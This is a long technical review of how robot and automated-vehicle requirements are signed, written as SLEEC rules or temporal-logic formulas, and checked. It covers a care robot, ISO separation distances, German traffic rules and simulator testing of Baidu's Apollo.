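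The scheme relies on a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same text always gives the same value, and in practice nobody can find a different text with that value. The procedure has six steps.

1. The client, who may be a person or a planning program, asks the robot which workflows it supports and puts together a queue.
2. The compliance service joins the description of each workflow to its parameters and hashes the result.
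3. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains. The structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final value is its root.
4. It signs the root with a private key that only it holds, and returns the signature to the client.
5. When the client asks the robot to run the queue, the robot's control software looks up the workflow descriptions stored on the robot. It sends them to the compliance service with the parameters and the signature.
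6. The service rebuilds the tree and checks the new root against the signature. If they match, the robot starts. If not, the client receives an error and the robot does not run the queue.

An example program has four steps: drive to a shelf, pick up a box, drive to a bench at 0.5 metres per second, and put the box down. The hashes of these steps are h1, h2, h3 and h4, and H(a, b) is the hash of a and b joined in that order. The table compares the approved program with two altered versions.

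| | Approved program | Speed in step 3 raised to 0.8 | Steps 2 and 3 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the steps | h1, h2, h3, h4 | h1, h2, **h3\***, h4 | h1, **h3**, **h2**, h4 |
| First pair | H(h1, h2) | H(h1, h2) | **H(h1, h3)** |
| Second pair | H(h3, h4) | **H(h3\*, h4)** | **H(h2, h4)** |
| Root | matches the signature | **does not match** | **does not match** |
| Result | the robot runs | the robot refuses | the robot refuses |

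The new speed changes one hash, which changes the root. The swap, which would send the robot to the bench before it had picked up the box, leaves all four hashes unchanged but changes the pairs. If the service had signed each step separately, all four signatures would still be valid and the swap would go unnoticed.

The robot would also refuse the program if somebody lowered the speed to 0.4, although that is probably safer. The hash shows only that something has changed. The designers plan to add "sanitizable" signatures, which would let authorised people change specified parts of a program after signing. They also prefer the tree to a single hash of the whole queue because it lets people find the altered part. However, this works only if somebody has kept the original hashes, since the client receives only the signature of the root.

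### The test on CHIMERA

The team tried the scheme on CHIMERA, a mobile manipulator that combines a MiR100 wheeled base with a UR10 industrial arm. The robot drove to a rack, scanned a printed tag with its wrist camera to locate the items, and loaded them onto itself. It then drove to a second place, scanned another tag and unloaded them. The program had a setup step followed by two rounds of driving, picking and placing.

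The team measured the data sent and the time taken for queues of different lengths. The request to the compliance service grew in proportion to the queue, because it contains every workflow. The signature stayed at 512 bytes, the size produced by the team's 4,096-bit key. Computing time also grew in proportion to the queue. A tree for n workflows needs fewer than 2n hashes, and the four-step example needs seven. Verification was faster than signing by a roughly constant amount.

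The team judged the overhead insignificant, which is plausible because the service checks the queue once, before the robot starts, and does not interrupt its movements. The measurements do not show how well the system would resist an attacker. In this implementation the compliance service also handled verification, so the robot had to be able to reach it and rely on its reply. With digital certificates, the robot's own software could check the signature instead.

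### An unchanged program is not necessarily a safe one

A valid signature proves that the queue is the one the compliance service signed, but the service does not judge whether the program is safe. In the design, a manager triggers the signature after the assessment and so takes responsibility for the program. If the manager relied on a wrong answer about the emergency stop, the signature still protects the defective program from change.

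The signature also covers only what goes into the hash. If a workflow calls an object detector by name, somebody could retrain the detector without changing the workflow's description, and the signature would remain valid. The same applies to the external service that chose products in complAI's flow chart. The software beneath the workflows needs its own protection too, because an attack on it could leave the signed queue unchanged. The paper's references include a 2019 case study of a remote attack that disabled safety on the MiR100, the same model of base that CHIMERA uses.

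complAI also designed a way to record how an approval came about. Each questionnaire answer, test result and expert opinion would go into a distributed ledger, a shared record of which every participating organisation holds a copy, so that the others would notice if one of them altered an old entry. Each entry would carry the signature of whoever made it. After an accident, investigators could then find out who had stated that the emergency stop worked, although the ledger would not have made the statement true.

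Even a justified change to a program invalidates its signature, and someone has to request a new one. Signing again takes little effort, but answering the questionnaire again may take days, so a company under time pressure may be tempted to skip the questionnaire. The compliance service should therefore refuse to sign a changed program until someone has recorded a new assessment of the parts the change affects.

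## Writing requirements as rules with deadlines and exceptions

A questionnaire can ask whether a robot calls for help promptly after a fall, but before a model checker can test this, somebody has to decide how long "promptly" is and what the robot should do if the user objects. The team then writes these decisions as rules in a language that gives each rule an exact meaning. The ALMI team used SLEEC for its care robot, and its three rules show that a short rule can express a lot but is easy to get wrong.

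### From a principle to a rule

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) introduces the method for deriving SLEEC rules and demonstrates it on a robot that helps people get dressed. A team first identifies the principles that matter for the robot, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. The team links each principle to something the robot can do or detect, and writes a preliminary rule. It then looks for social, legal and ethical concerns that the rule raises, resolves conflicts where it can, and adds exceptions.

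A robot cannot detect autonomy, so the team needs an observable proxy for it. In the ALMI rule for falls, the proxy is the user's assent to a call. Some of what autonomy means can be lost at each step of this translation.

| Step | Result for the fall | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Respect the user's autonomy | |
| Stand-in | The user assents to a call for help | A confused user may agree to something she does not understand |
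| Capability | Speech recognition supplies the measure humanAssents | The robot may mishear her, or treat silence as a refusal |
| Rule | Without assent, no call for four minutes | Her other choices, such as who should come, are left out |

The final rule does not reveal any of these losses, so the team should keep a record of every step.

One principle usually leads to several rules. For dignity in adult care, Townsend and colleagues suggest that a robot should address the user by her preferred title and let her do the things she likes to do herself, such as making tea. The first rule only requires the robot to store her title, but the second is harder to follow because the robot has to know her preferences and hold back even when it could do the job faster.

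Calinescu and colleagues want ethicists, lawyers, sociologists, developers, regulators and users to help write the requirements. Lawyers can identify duties the team may not trade away, and ethicists can show where a rule favours one value over another. Sociologists may know how customs differ between households. Developers know what the robot can detect, and regulators know what evidence they would accept. A user who has fallen before may know better than any of them whether four minutes is too long to lie on a kitchen floor.

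The people who write these requirements often misunderstand one another. According to Calinescu and colleagues, non-technical participants tend to propose requirements that are technically infeasible, while engineers tend to overlook subtleties in the norms. For example, a carer might ask the robot to call for help "when she seems unwell". A developer then has to ask which signs the carer means and whether the robot has a sensor for them. If it doesn't, the team can add a sensor, choose another sign the robot can detect, or drop the rule.

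### The parts of a SLEEC rule

*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines the language and its mathematical meaning. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped design the wording. They strongly preferred "unless" to the "if-then-else" of programming languages, because they found it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

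A SLEEC specification lists the robot's capabilities, then states the rules. The table uses the researchers' example of a firefighting drone, which films burning buildings and can sound an alarm to warn people that it is recording.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| event | names something that happens at an instant | CameraStart |
| measure | names a value the robot can read: true or false, a number, or a step on a scale | personNearby, temperature, windSpeed |
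| constant | names a fixed setting | ALARM_DEADLINE |
| when ... then | links a trigger to a response | when CameraStart then SoundAlarm |
| and | adds a condition to the trigger | when CameraStart and personNearby |
| within | sets a deadline | SoundAlarm within 2 seconds |
| otherwise | gives a fallback if the deadline passes | otherwise GoHome |
| not ... within | bans an event for a time | not GoHome within 5 minutes |
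| unless | gives an exception, with or without a new response | unless personNearby then GoHome |

Rules can introduce an alternative with "otherwise" or "unless". "Otherwise" applies when the robot has not given the normal response by the deadline, perhaps because its loudspeaker is broken. "Unless" applies when a condition holds, whether or not the robot could have given the normal response. A ban always needs a time limit, because without one a single trigger would ban the event forever.

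Constants let the rule writers leave a value open until deployment when they cannot or should not choose it. The drone's alarm deadline may depend on the hardware, and a care robot's waiting time on the user. However, the model checker needs a number, and its result holds only for that number. If the engineers check the drone with a deadline of three seconds and the operator later sets it to ten, the engineers have to run the check again.

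### The care robot's three rules

Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for the ALMI robot. R1 covers meal reminders:

```
when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes
unless userOccupied then RemindLater
```

R2 covers the smoke alarm and has no exception:

```
when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes
```

R3 covers falls. Its main part requires a call for help:

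```
when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

The same rule continues with an exception for a user who does not agree to the call:

```
unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

The table shows which response applies in each situation.

| Situation | Rule | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| A meal is due and the user is free | R1 | Tell her within ten minutes |
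| A meal is due and she is busy with something private | R1, exception | Put the notice off |
| The smoke alarm sounds | R2 | Call for help within two minutes, whatever she wants |
| She is on the floor and agrees to a call | R3 | Call within four minutes |
| She is on the floor and refuses | R3, exception | Do not call for four minutes |
| She is on the floor and unconscious | R3, exception | Do not call for four minutes |

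The last row shows the mistake in the fall rule described earlier. The smoke and fall rules can also conflict if their triggers occur close together.

R3 bans the call for four minutes but does not require it afterwards, so a robot that never called would still comply. The exception in R1 sets no deadline for the next reminder. If the team wants that reminder within half an hour, it has to write another rule, such as "when RemindLater then InformUser within 30 minutes".

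Getir Yaman and colleagues define a semantics in which the value of a measure is always available at once, and a rule uses the values that hold when its trigger occurs. In reality, the robot has to ask a question and wait for a reply, so humanAssents stands for a short conversation. If the user refuses and changes her mind a minute later, R3 as written still forbids the call for the remaining three minutes. A team that wants to respect the second answer could add an event for it and a rule triggered by that event, but would also have to shorten or lift the ban in R3.

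### Two meanings of "unless"

The robot's response can depend on what "unless" means. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) translate SLEEC rules into classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false. They take "A unless B", on its own, to mean only "if not B, then A". Someone who hears "the robot calls for help unless the user objects" will probably infer that it does not call if she objects, but the speaker could add "and if she objects, it may still call when she is bleeding" without contradiction.

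This is why R3 needs the words "then not CallEmergencySupport". Without them, a refusal would release the robot from its duty to call, but the robot would still be allowed to call.

Their main example is a rule for a nursing home. When the user asks, the robot opens the curtains, unless she is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. For a trigger T, exceptions E1 and E2, and responses A0, A1 and A2, the translation is:

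(T ∧ ¬E1 → A0) ∧ (T ∧ E1 ∧ ¬E2 → A1) ∧ (T ∧ E1 ∧ E2 → A2)

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if ... then". In this nested reading, the second exception is an exception to the first, so it has no effect unless the first one holds. In the semantics of Getir Yaman and colleagues, the last exception whose condition holds determines the response, regardless of whether the earlier ones hold. The two readings differ in one of the four possible cases, when the second exception's condition holds and the first's does not.

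| First exception holds | Second exception holds | Nested reading | Last-exception reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | A0 | A0 |
| yes | no | A1 | A1 |
| yes | yes | A2 | A2 |
| no | yes | **A0** | **A2** |

The nested and last-exception readings give the same result for the curtain rule, because A0 and A2 both open the curtains, but they differ on one of the drone's rules. The drone must sound its alarm when the camera starts, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case nothing is required. If it is 40°C and nobody is nearby, the drone must sound the alarm on the nested reading but not on the last-exception reading.

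The ambiguity can persist even in a technical paper. *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* (Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to build SLEEC rules into robots that use ROS, a common software framework. In its version of the curtain rule, the robot warns a distressed user before opening the curtains. According to the text, the active exception is the last one whose condition holds, but the formula also requires all the earlier exceptions to hold. If a user is dressed but distressed, the robot will therefore give the warning if it is programmed from the text but not if it is programmed from the formula.

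A team can prevent this by filling in such a table for every rule with more than one exception and asking the people who wrote the rule to confirm each row. Two exceptions need four rows and three need eight, so the work is manageable for most rules.

Logic also lets software answer questions about a whole set of rules, such as whether the robot could ever have a duty to open the curtains while the user is undressed. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules entails a given duty is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every set. In the worst case, the work may double with each additional yes-or-no fact, and 30 such facts have more than a billion combinations.

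This is not a problem for the ALMI rules, which use only two measures. Modern solvers can often handle much larger problems because they can rule out many combinations at once. When the robot is running and its sensors have supplied the values, it has only one combination to check. Troquard and colleagues also identify a form of rule that software can always handle quickly, in which every condition is negative and every duty is positive, but they call such restrictions drastic.

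The translation into classical logic does not represent time, so it cannot express the ten minutes in R1. Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP partly because it represents time, and partly because they could use the same translation to check the rules against each other and the robot against the rules.

### Obligation, permission and priority

In the classical translation, the duty to open the curtains and the duty not to open them are two separate variables, so both can be true without contradiction unless someone adds a statement that they exclude each other. In deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, the conflict follows from the meaning of "obligatory". Defeasible versions also let a stronger rule override a weaker one. Troquard and colleagues consider classical logic sufficient for rules that follow the SLEEC pattern, but see great value in specialised formalisms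 for more complex norms.

A house rule may forbid the robot to record video in the bedroom, while a second rule permits recording if the user has asked for it. In defeasible deontic logic, the team writes both rules and gives the second priority. If the user asks, the robot may then record but does not have to. SLEEC has no separate word for permission. An "unless" without a response switches off only the rule it belongs to, so any other rule that bans recording still applies.

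In SLEEC, exceptions are written inside each rule. If the team decides that national law prevails over house rules, it has to find and edit every house rule that the law affects. A logic with priorities can instead keep the ranking separate from the rules.

SLEEC rules also differ from some deontic logics in how they treat missed duties. Suppose a SLEEC rule requires the drone to sound its alarm within two seconds, with an "otherwise" clause that requires it to fly home. If the drone misses the alarm and flies home, it has satisfied the rule. Some deontic logics would still record a breach, followed by a remedy. This could matter to an accident investigator who wants to know how often the drone missed its first duty.

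The extra formalism is hardly worth learning for three rules about one robot. It becomes more useful when a catalogue combines statutes, standards and household preferences that carry different authority.

### Scoring vague conditions

The curtain rule depends on whether the user is "highly distressed", which is a matter of degree. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose handling such terms with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. They also replace "unless" with "if-then-else", which removes the ambiguity about exceptions.

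The user can define "dressed" by giving each type of garment a score. In one example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, and a nightgown 0.8, and the user counts as dressed when the total is at least 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers total 0.9, which is enough, but a hat and one sock total far less than 0.8.

For distress, the software uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature.

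1. It works out how far each reading counts as low, medium or high. A heart rate between two ranges may belong partly to both.
2. It applies rules such as "if the person is old and all three readings are high, distress is high". The weight of each rule equals its weakest match.
3. It gives low distress the value 0.2, medium 0.5 and high 0.8, and takes the weighted average of the rules' results.
4. It compares the average with a threshold of 0.6.

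In the worked example, the score is 0.635, so the robot would open the curtains for an undressed user. If only the medium and high rules apply, a weighted average of 0.635 means that the medium rules have 55% of the weight and the high rules 45%. The user then counts as highly distressed even though the evidence for medium distress is slightly stronger. With a threshold of 0.65, the robot would not open the curtains.

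The numbers make the judgement explicit, which is better than a programmer's private guess. But the final decision still depends on a sharp cutoff, so scores of 0.59 and 0.61 lead to opposite actions. With three age groups and three levels for each reading, somebody also has to assign a distress level to 81 combinations. The readings may not even measure distress, since exercise raises the heart rate and an infection raises body temperature. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method on this one case and do not test it with users. A team that adopted it would need to compare the scores with what users and carers report, and ask a lawyer whether the feature counts as emotion recognition under the AI Act.

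### Language models as rule writers

Legal exam results are weak evidence that a language model can reliably translate a paragraph of guidance into a SLEEC rule, though the task seems to suit one. Guitton, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible automatically processable regulation*, cite studies in which GPT-3.5 scored below the human average on the American bar exam, while GPT-4 passed and outperformed human candidates. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an examiner may give credit for a mostly correct answer, and a mostly correct rule can still make the robot do the opposite of what its writers wanted.

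For example, a model might draft the fall rule like this:

```
when HumanOnFloor and humanAssents
then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes
```

The draft is valid SLEEC, reads well and requires the same call when the user agrees, but it omits the ban. If she refuses, no part of the rule applies and the robot may call immediately. A syntax check would accept this draft, although it would reject one that kept the ban but left out its time limit.

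To measure how often a model makes such mistakes, a team needs requirements for which experts have already agreed on the correct rules, and it has to compare meanings instead of wording. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) note in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* that the same SLEEC rule can have several logically equivalent formulations. They use a normalised form that replaces exceptions with equivalent ordinary logic. Software could put the draft and the experts' rule into this form and search for a situation in which they require different things. For the draft above, it would find the refusal. The useful error rate is the share of drafts with such a situation, which is likely to be higher than the share with syntax errors.

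When a model checker finds an inconsistency between rules, it returns a counterexample that a lawyer or ethicist may struggle to read. SLEEC-LLM, a tool presented in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025), uses a language model to explain the counterexample in ordinary language.

This is a safer use than drafting, because the model checker still determines whether the rules are inconsistent. If the explanation is wrong, the experts may choose a poor repair. Running the checker again will show whether the repaired rules are consistent, but not whether the new rule expresses what the experts meant, so someone who understands the original requirement has to read it.

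### Can law and ethics be codified?

Researchers translated the British Nationality Act into logic in the 1980s, and people have argued ever since about what such translations lose. Guitton and colleagues explain that laws are often vague on purpose, so that they apply broadly and courts can interpret them. For instance, traffic rules may require "a suitable gap" before a driver overtakes, without giving a distance. The right distance depends on speed, acceleration and weather. A machine needs numbers for all of them, and the programmer chooses those numbers alone if nobody discusses them.

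In *Compliance, Regtech, and smart legal ecosystems*, Casanovas, Hashmi and colleagues quote a 2016 paper's claim that most compliance methods neglect the question of whether they represent the norms faithfully.

Guitton and colleagues propose that several people with different backgrounds independently mark the vague passages and write down how they understand them. They then try to agree on a common version in a controlled language, a restricted form of English that both lawyers and computers can process. If they cannot agree, they document the disagreement, and the system implements every interpretation and notifies its users that alternatives exist. It can also bring in a human operator when the result is uncertain.

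This works well for a benefits calculator, which can show two answers and let an official decide. A robot next to a person on the floor has to either call for help or not. It can ask a human operator, but asking uses up some of the four minutes, and the operator may not answer. For urgent actions, the team therefore has to choose one interpretation in advance.

Ethical principles are also difficult because well-informed people may disagree about them. A user may not want strangers in her home every time she slips, while her daughter wants an immediate call. The four-minute wait is a compromise. It doesn't follow from the principle of autonomy, and another team could reasonably have chosen two minutes or ten.

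Townsend and colleagues accept much of this. They hold that applying a principle always involves judgement and may lead people to revise the principle. In their view, consultation gives the rules legitimacy but may uncover deeper disagreements, and some moral conflicts may never be resolved. Leaving the decision to a machine would not help, because people would then argue about whether the machine had the right to make it.

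In practice, Calinescu and colleagues treat rules as defaults and add exceptions as problems come to light, but the list of exceptions is never complete. They cite Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance, and they call for formal criteria for when to stop adding exceptions. A care robot's few capabilities make the task easier, since the rules need only govern what it can do, but the situations it meets are less limited. For example, the event HumanOnFloor may also occur when the user is stretching or looking for a spoon under the table, and rule R3 would then require a call if she cheerfully says yes to whatever the robot asks.

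The objection is strongest against the claim that a rule captures everything a law or principle means. It is a weaker reason not to write rules, because the robot will wait for some length of time after a refusal whether or not anybody has discussed how long. The user's daughter can challenge the waiting time if it is in a written rule, with the names of the people who chose it and the alternatives they rejected, but she may never learn that anyone made a choice if it appears only in the program.

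## Writing safety distances and traffic law as formulas over motion

SLEEC rules suit events, because a call for help either happens within four minutes or it does not. A requirement to keep a safe distance from people is harder to write as a SLEEC rule, because the robot's distance from people changes continuously, the safe distance depends on the robot's speed, and coming 1 cm too close is much less serious than coming 50 cm too close. Engineers therefore write such requirements as formulas over signals, which are values that change over time, such as distance or speed.

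### A formula that returns a margin

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always" and F means "eventually". *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) expresses traffic rules for German dual carriageways in linear temporal logic, which can describe the order of events but not how long they take. Metric temporal logic adds time intervals, so F[0,2] means "at some moment in the next two seconds", but its basic statements are still either true or false. *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016) describes signal temporal logic as an extension to real-valued signals. Its formulas can also compare a measured value with a limit.

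For a robot near a person, the main rule fits in one short formula:

G (d ≥ S)

Here d is the distance between the robot and the person, and S is the distance the robot has to keep. The formula means that d is at least S at every moment.

A recorded motion either satisfies this formula or breaks it, but software can also calculate by how much. This signed margin is called the robustness of the motion. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) sets out both the yes-or-no meaning and the margin.

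| Statement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| x ≤ c | c − x |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always A | the smallest value over the period |
| eventually A | the largest value over the period |

If a robot may never exceed 1.0 m/s and its log shows speeds of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2 m/s, the margins are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2 m/s. The robustness is the smallest margin, −0.2 m/s. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that positive robustness guarantees that the motion satisfies the formula, and negative robustness guarantees that the motion violates it. If the robustness is exactly zero, the result depends on whether the robot is allowed to move at the limit itself.

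Engineers can use the margin to find robots that pass but come close to failing. A robot that passes 1,000 trials with a margin of 2 cm deserves more attention than one that passes with 40 cm. But the standard definition keeps only the worst moment, so a robot that is too close for a tenth of a second can score the same as one that is too close for a minute. If a rule combines a speed and a distance with "and", the software takes the smaller number even though one is in metres per second and the other in metres. Engineers therefore have to put both on a common scale, and their choice of scale affects which breach looks worse.

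### The protective separation distance

The formula requires a value for S. For industrial robots, the starting point is ISO/TS 15066, published as ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). A test protocol from the COVR project, *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, quotes the standard's definition of the protective separation distance, which is the shortest permissible distance between any moving hazardous part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace. This distance is meant to ensure that the robot can always stop before the person reaches it.

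ISO (2025) now places the separation distance in Annex L of ISO 10218-2. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard on this point has to apply it. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) writes the ISO/TS 15066 calculation as a sum, which has four main parts:

S = v_h T + v_r t_r + b + Z

The speeds of the human and the robot are v_h and v_r. The reaction time t_r runs from the person's approach to the start of braking, and the stopping time runs from the start of braking to standstill. T is the sum of these two times. The robot's braking distance is b. Z is the sum of three allowances: one for how far a body part can enter the zone before the sensor detects it, one for uncertainty about the robot's position, and one for uncertainty about the person's position. The table uses illustrative values.

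| Part of the sum | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| The robot moves on while it reacts | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| The robot brakes | given | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion and uncertainty | given | 0.15 m |
| **Required distance S** | | **1.04 m** |

The margin is +0.16 m when the person is 1.20 m away and −0.14 m when the person is 0.90 m away. A recording that contains both moments has a robustness of −0.14 m.

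The robot can restore the margin by slowing down. If it slows to 0.5 m/s and can brake equally hard, it stops in half the time and S falls to about 0.64 m, which leaves a margin of +0.26 m at a separation of 0.90 m. Speed and separation monitoring works this way, slowing the robot as people approach. The manufacturing system recalculated S every 0.1 seconds. In that time, a person and a robot approaching each other at the speeds in the table get 0.26 m closer, which is more than the margin at a separation of 1.20 m. The reaction time therefore has to include the wait for the next reading.

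The short formula G (d ≥ S) also needs a condition, because the definition concerns moving parts. As written, it forbids a person to touch a robot that is standing still. A better version is G (moving → d ≥ S).

Even this version does not suit all of the ALMI robot's job, because the robot cannot hand somebody a pan from a metre away. For contact, *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes power and force limiting, which caps the energy that a collision can transfer to the body. The care team would be using either method voluntarily. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists consumer products for the home and service robots that interact with the public among the exclusions in the new ISO 10218-1. ISO/TS 15066 did not apply to non-industrial robots either, although ISO notes that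 its principles can be useful for them.

### How the verdict depends on the inputs

Most inputs to this calculation are assumptions or measurements that can be wrong. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s comes from a standard, and guidance from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, also applies it to three-dimensional detection zones. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites the same figure for a walking body, but 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm. Using 2.0 m/s in the example above raises S to 1.20 m, which leaves no margin at a distance of 1.20 m.

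The industrial baseline in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses a human speed of 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² and an allowance of 0.25 m. For a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, these settings give a required distance of 1.48 m, so a person standing 1.20 m away would be 28 cm too close.

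Conditions can also change after engineers have set the values. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the reaction takes 60 milliseconds longer, the deceleration drops to 1.2 m/s² and the sensing allowance rises by 0.10 m. The required distance grows by 0.956 m to about 2.86 m, and weaker braking accounts for 0.70 m of that increase. If the person stays 2.0 m away, the margin falls from about +0.10 m to −0.86 m. The calculation should therefore use validated worst-case values, and a change of payload or a worn brake is a reason to repeat it.

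A walking robot's stopping time is uncertain because it depends on the balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* therefore reports its safety distance as a bound based on the worst measured stop and does not claim that the bound is certified.

Larger allowances are safer but can make a robot almost useless. In 15,000 seconds of simulation, the baseline of Parma and colleagues completed only 41 laps of its pick-and-place task. A controller that predicted the person's movement and could leave its path completed 994, but it strayed far from the path, which could cause collisions with other equipment. In the manufacturing system, production took only 11% longer than it did without interventions. The studies used different robots and tasks, so the results are not a ranking of the methods, but they show why a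 company may want a smaller allowance.

### German traffic law

Researchers have taken this approach furthest with road vehicles, which already have detailed legal rules about motion. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) encodes nine rules for German motorways in metric temporal logic. The four general rules require vehicles to keep a safe distance, respect speed limits, and avoid braking unnecessarily or obstructing the flow of traffic. The other five cover stopping, passing on the right, reversing and U-turns, the emergency lane in congestion, and vehicles joining the motorway.

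Their method has four steps.

1. They collect the relevant passages from the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers.
2. They rewrite each rule precisely in ordinary language, which lawyers can still check.
3. They define the building blocks, such as "is in the same lane" or "cuts in".
4. They combine these into a formula.

The safe-distance formula requires the car to keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle cut in within the last t_c seconds. The exception is necessary because a driver who cuts in can suddenly remove the safe gap, and the car behind needs time to restore it. A longer t_c allows more close following, while a very short one would treat another driver's manoeuvre as the car's violation or push the car to brake hard.

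"Safe" means that the car can avoid a collision even if the vehicles ahead suddenly stop. This definition turns a legal term into a physical condition, but checking it requires assumptions about reaction time and braking. For example, suppose the car and the one ahead are both travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s), with a gap of 20 m.

| Assumption | Safe distance | Margin at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction 0.3 s, both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 9 m | +11 m |
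| Reaction 1.0 s, both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 30 m | −10 m |
| Reaction 0.3 s, the car behind brakes at only 6 m/s² | about 28 m | about −8 m |

Whether the driver in the recording broke the law depends on which row of values is used. An automated car may well react in 0.3 seconds, so its manufacturer could justify using the first row on a dry road. Both braking figures would have to change on a wet road.

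The ban on braking without good reason is harder to formalise, because a reason is not a physical quantity. The researchers replaced "good reason" with three cases in which braking is permitted. With no vehicle ahead, the car may brake as long as it stays within a set deceleration limit. With an obstacle ahead, the limit applies to the difference between the car's acceleration and the obstacle's. If the car is already closer than the safe distance to the vehicle ahead, it may brake as hard as it needs to. All other abrupt braking counts as unnecessary. A driver who brakes hard on an empty road because a police officer is waving from the hard shoulder would therefore break the rule, although any court would accept the reason. The third case depends on the safe distance, so the assumed reaction time also affects which braking counts as justified.

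Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic rules are vague because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, whereas an automated vehicle records the scene and can apply exact rules. The argument is fair for speeds and distances but weaker for the reasons behind a manoeuvre, since a recording may show everything the car did without showing why. They evaluated their rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. If most ordinary drivers in such recordings violate a rule, the formula has probably missed an exception, but it is also possible that most drivers follow too closely, and the violation rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

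Junctions need more rules. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022) cite figures attributing 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019 to mistakes about priority. They encoded rules for junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither, and evaluated them on more than 2,000 recorded and simulated road users. They assigned a priority of 1 to a stop sign, 2 to a give-way sign, 3 to an unsigned approach, and 4 or 5 to a priority road, depending on the direction of travel. The vehicle with the higher number goes first.

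These values come from the regulations, so they involve less judgement than a braking limit. The choice of assumptions matters more. The model leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and railway vehicles, ignores signals from police officers, and assumes the car has an unobstructed view. A car could therefore satisfy every formula and still run over somebody on a crossing. To get a useful result for a delivery robot in a town, an assessor would have to add the missing road users.

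### Testing driving software against Chinese traffic law

In a simulator, researchers can create situations that lead a particular driving system to break the law, whereas recorded traffic shows how people drive. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) did this with versions 5.0 and 6.0 of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in the LGSVL simulator. It expresses traffic laws in a language based on signal temporal logic, from the driver's point of view, so that the same formula works on any map.

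Their language could describe 57 of 60 provisions in China's road traffic regulations, and 24 were testable. It could not express the duty to obey ferry staff, for example. The simulator had no railway tracks, so provisions involving them could not be tested. None of the 12 motorway provisions was testable either.

The search uses robustness as a guide. For a rule such as "always stay below 80 km/h", the software lists the ways to break it and starts with random traffic scenes. It keeps the scenes that come closest to a violation, changes and combines them, and tries again. A scene in which the car reaches 78 km/h is more promising than one in which it reaches 50 km/h, but a yes-or-no result would miss the difference because both scenes pass.

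Apollo broke 14 of the laws. In addition, 173 of the generated scenes led to accidents, 77 with version 5.0 and 96 with version 6.0. The researchers attribute the difference to version 6.0's deep learning model, which drove more aggressively. Out of 82 possible kinds of violation, the guided search covered only slightly more than random testing did, between 0.75 and 4.75 more on average, depending on the scenario and the version.

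Some of the violations depend on how the researchers interpreted the law. The table compares the traffic light rules in Article 38 with the researchers' encoding, which counts a car as moving if its speed is above 0.5 km/h.

| Article 38 | The formula |
|---|---|
| On green, vehicles may pass, but turning vehicles must not obstruct others | A car within 2 m of the stop line or junction, with nobody ahead who has priority, moves within two time steps |
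| On yellow, vehicles past the stop line may continue | A car on the line or in the junction moves within two time steps |
| No explicit rule for vehicles that have yet to reach the line on yellow | A car up to 3.5 m before the line stops within three time steps |
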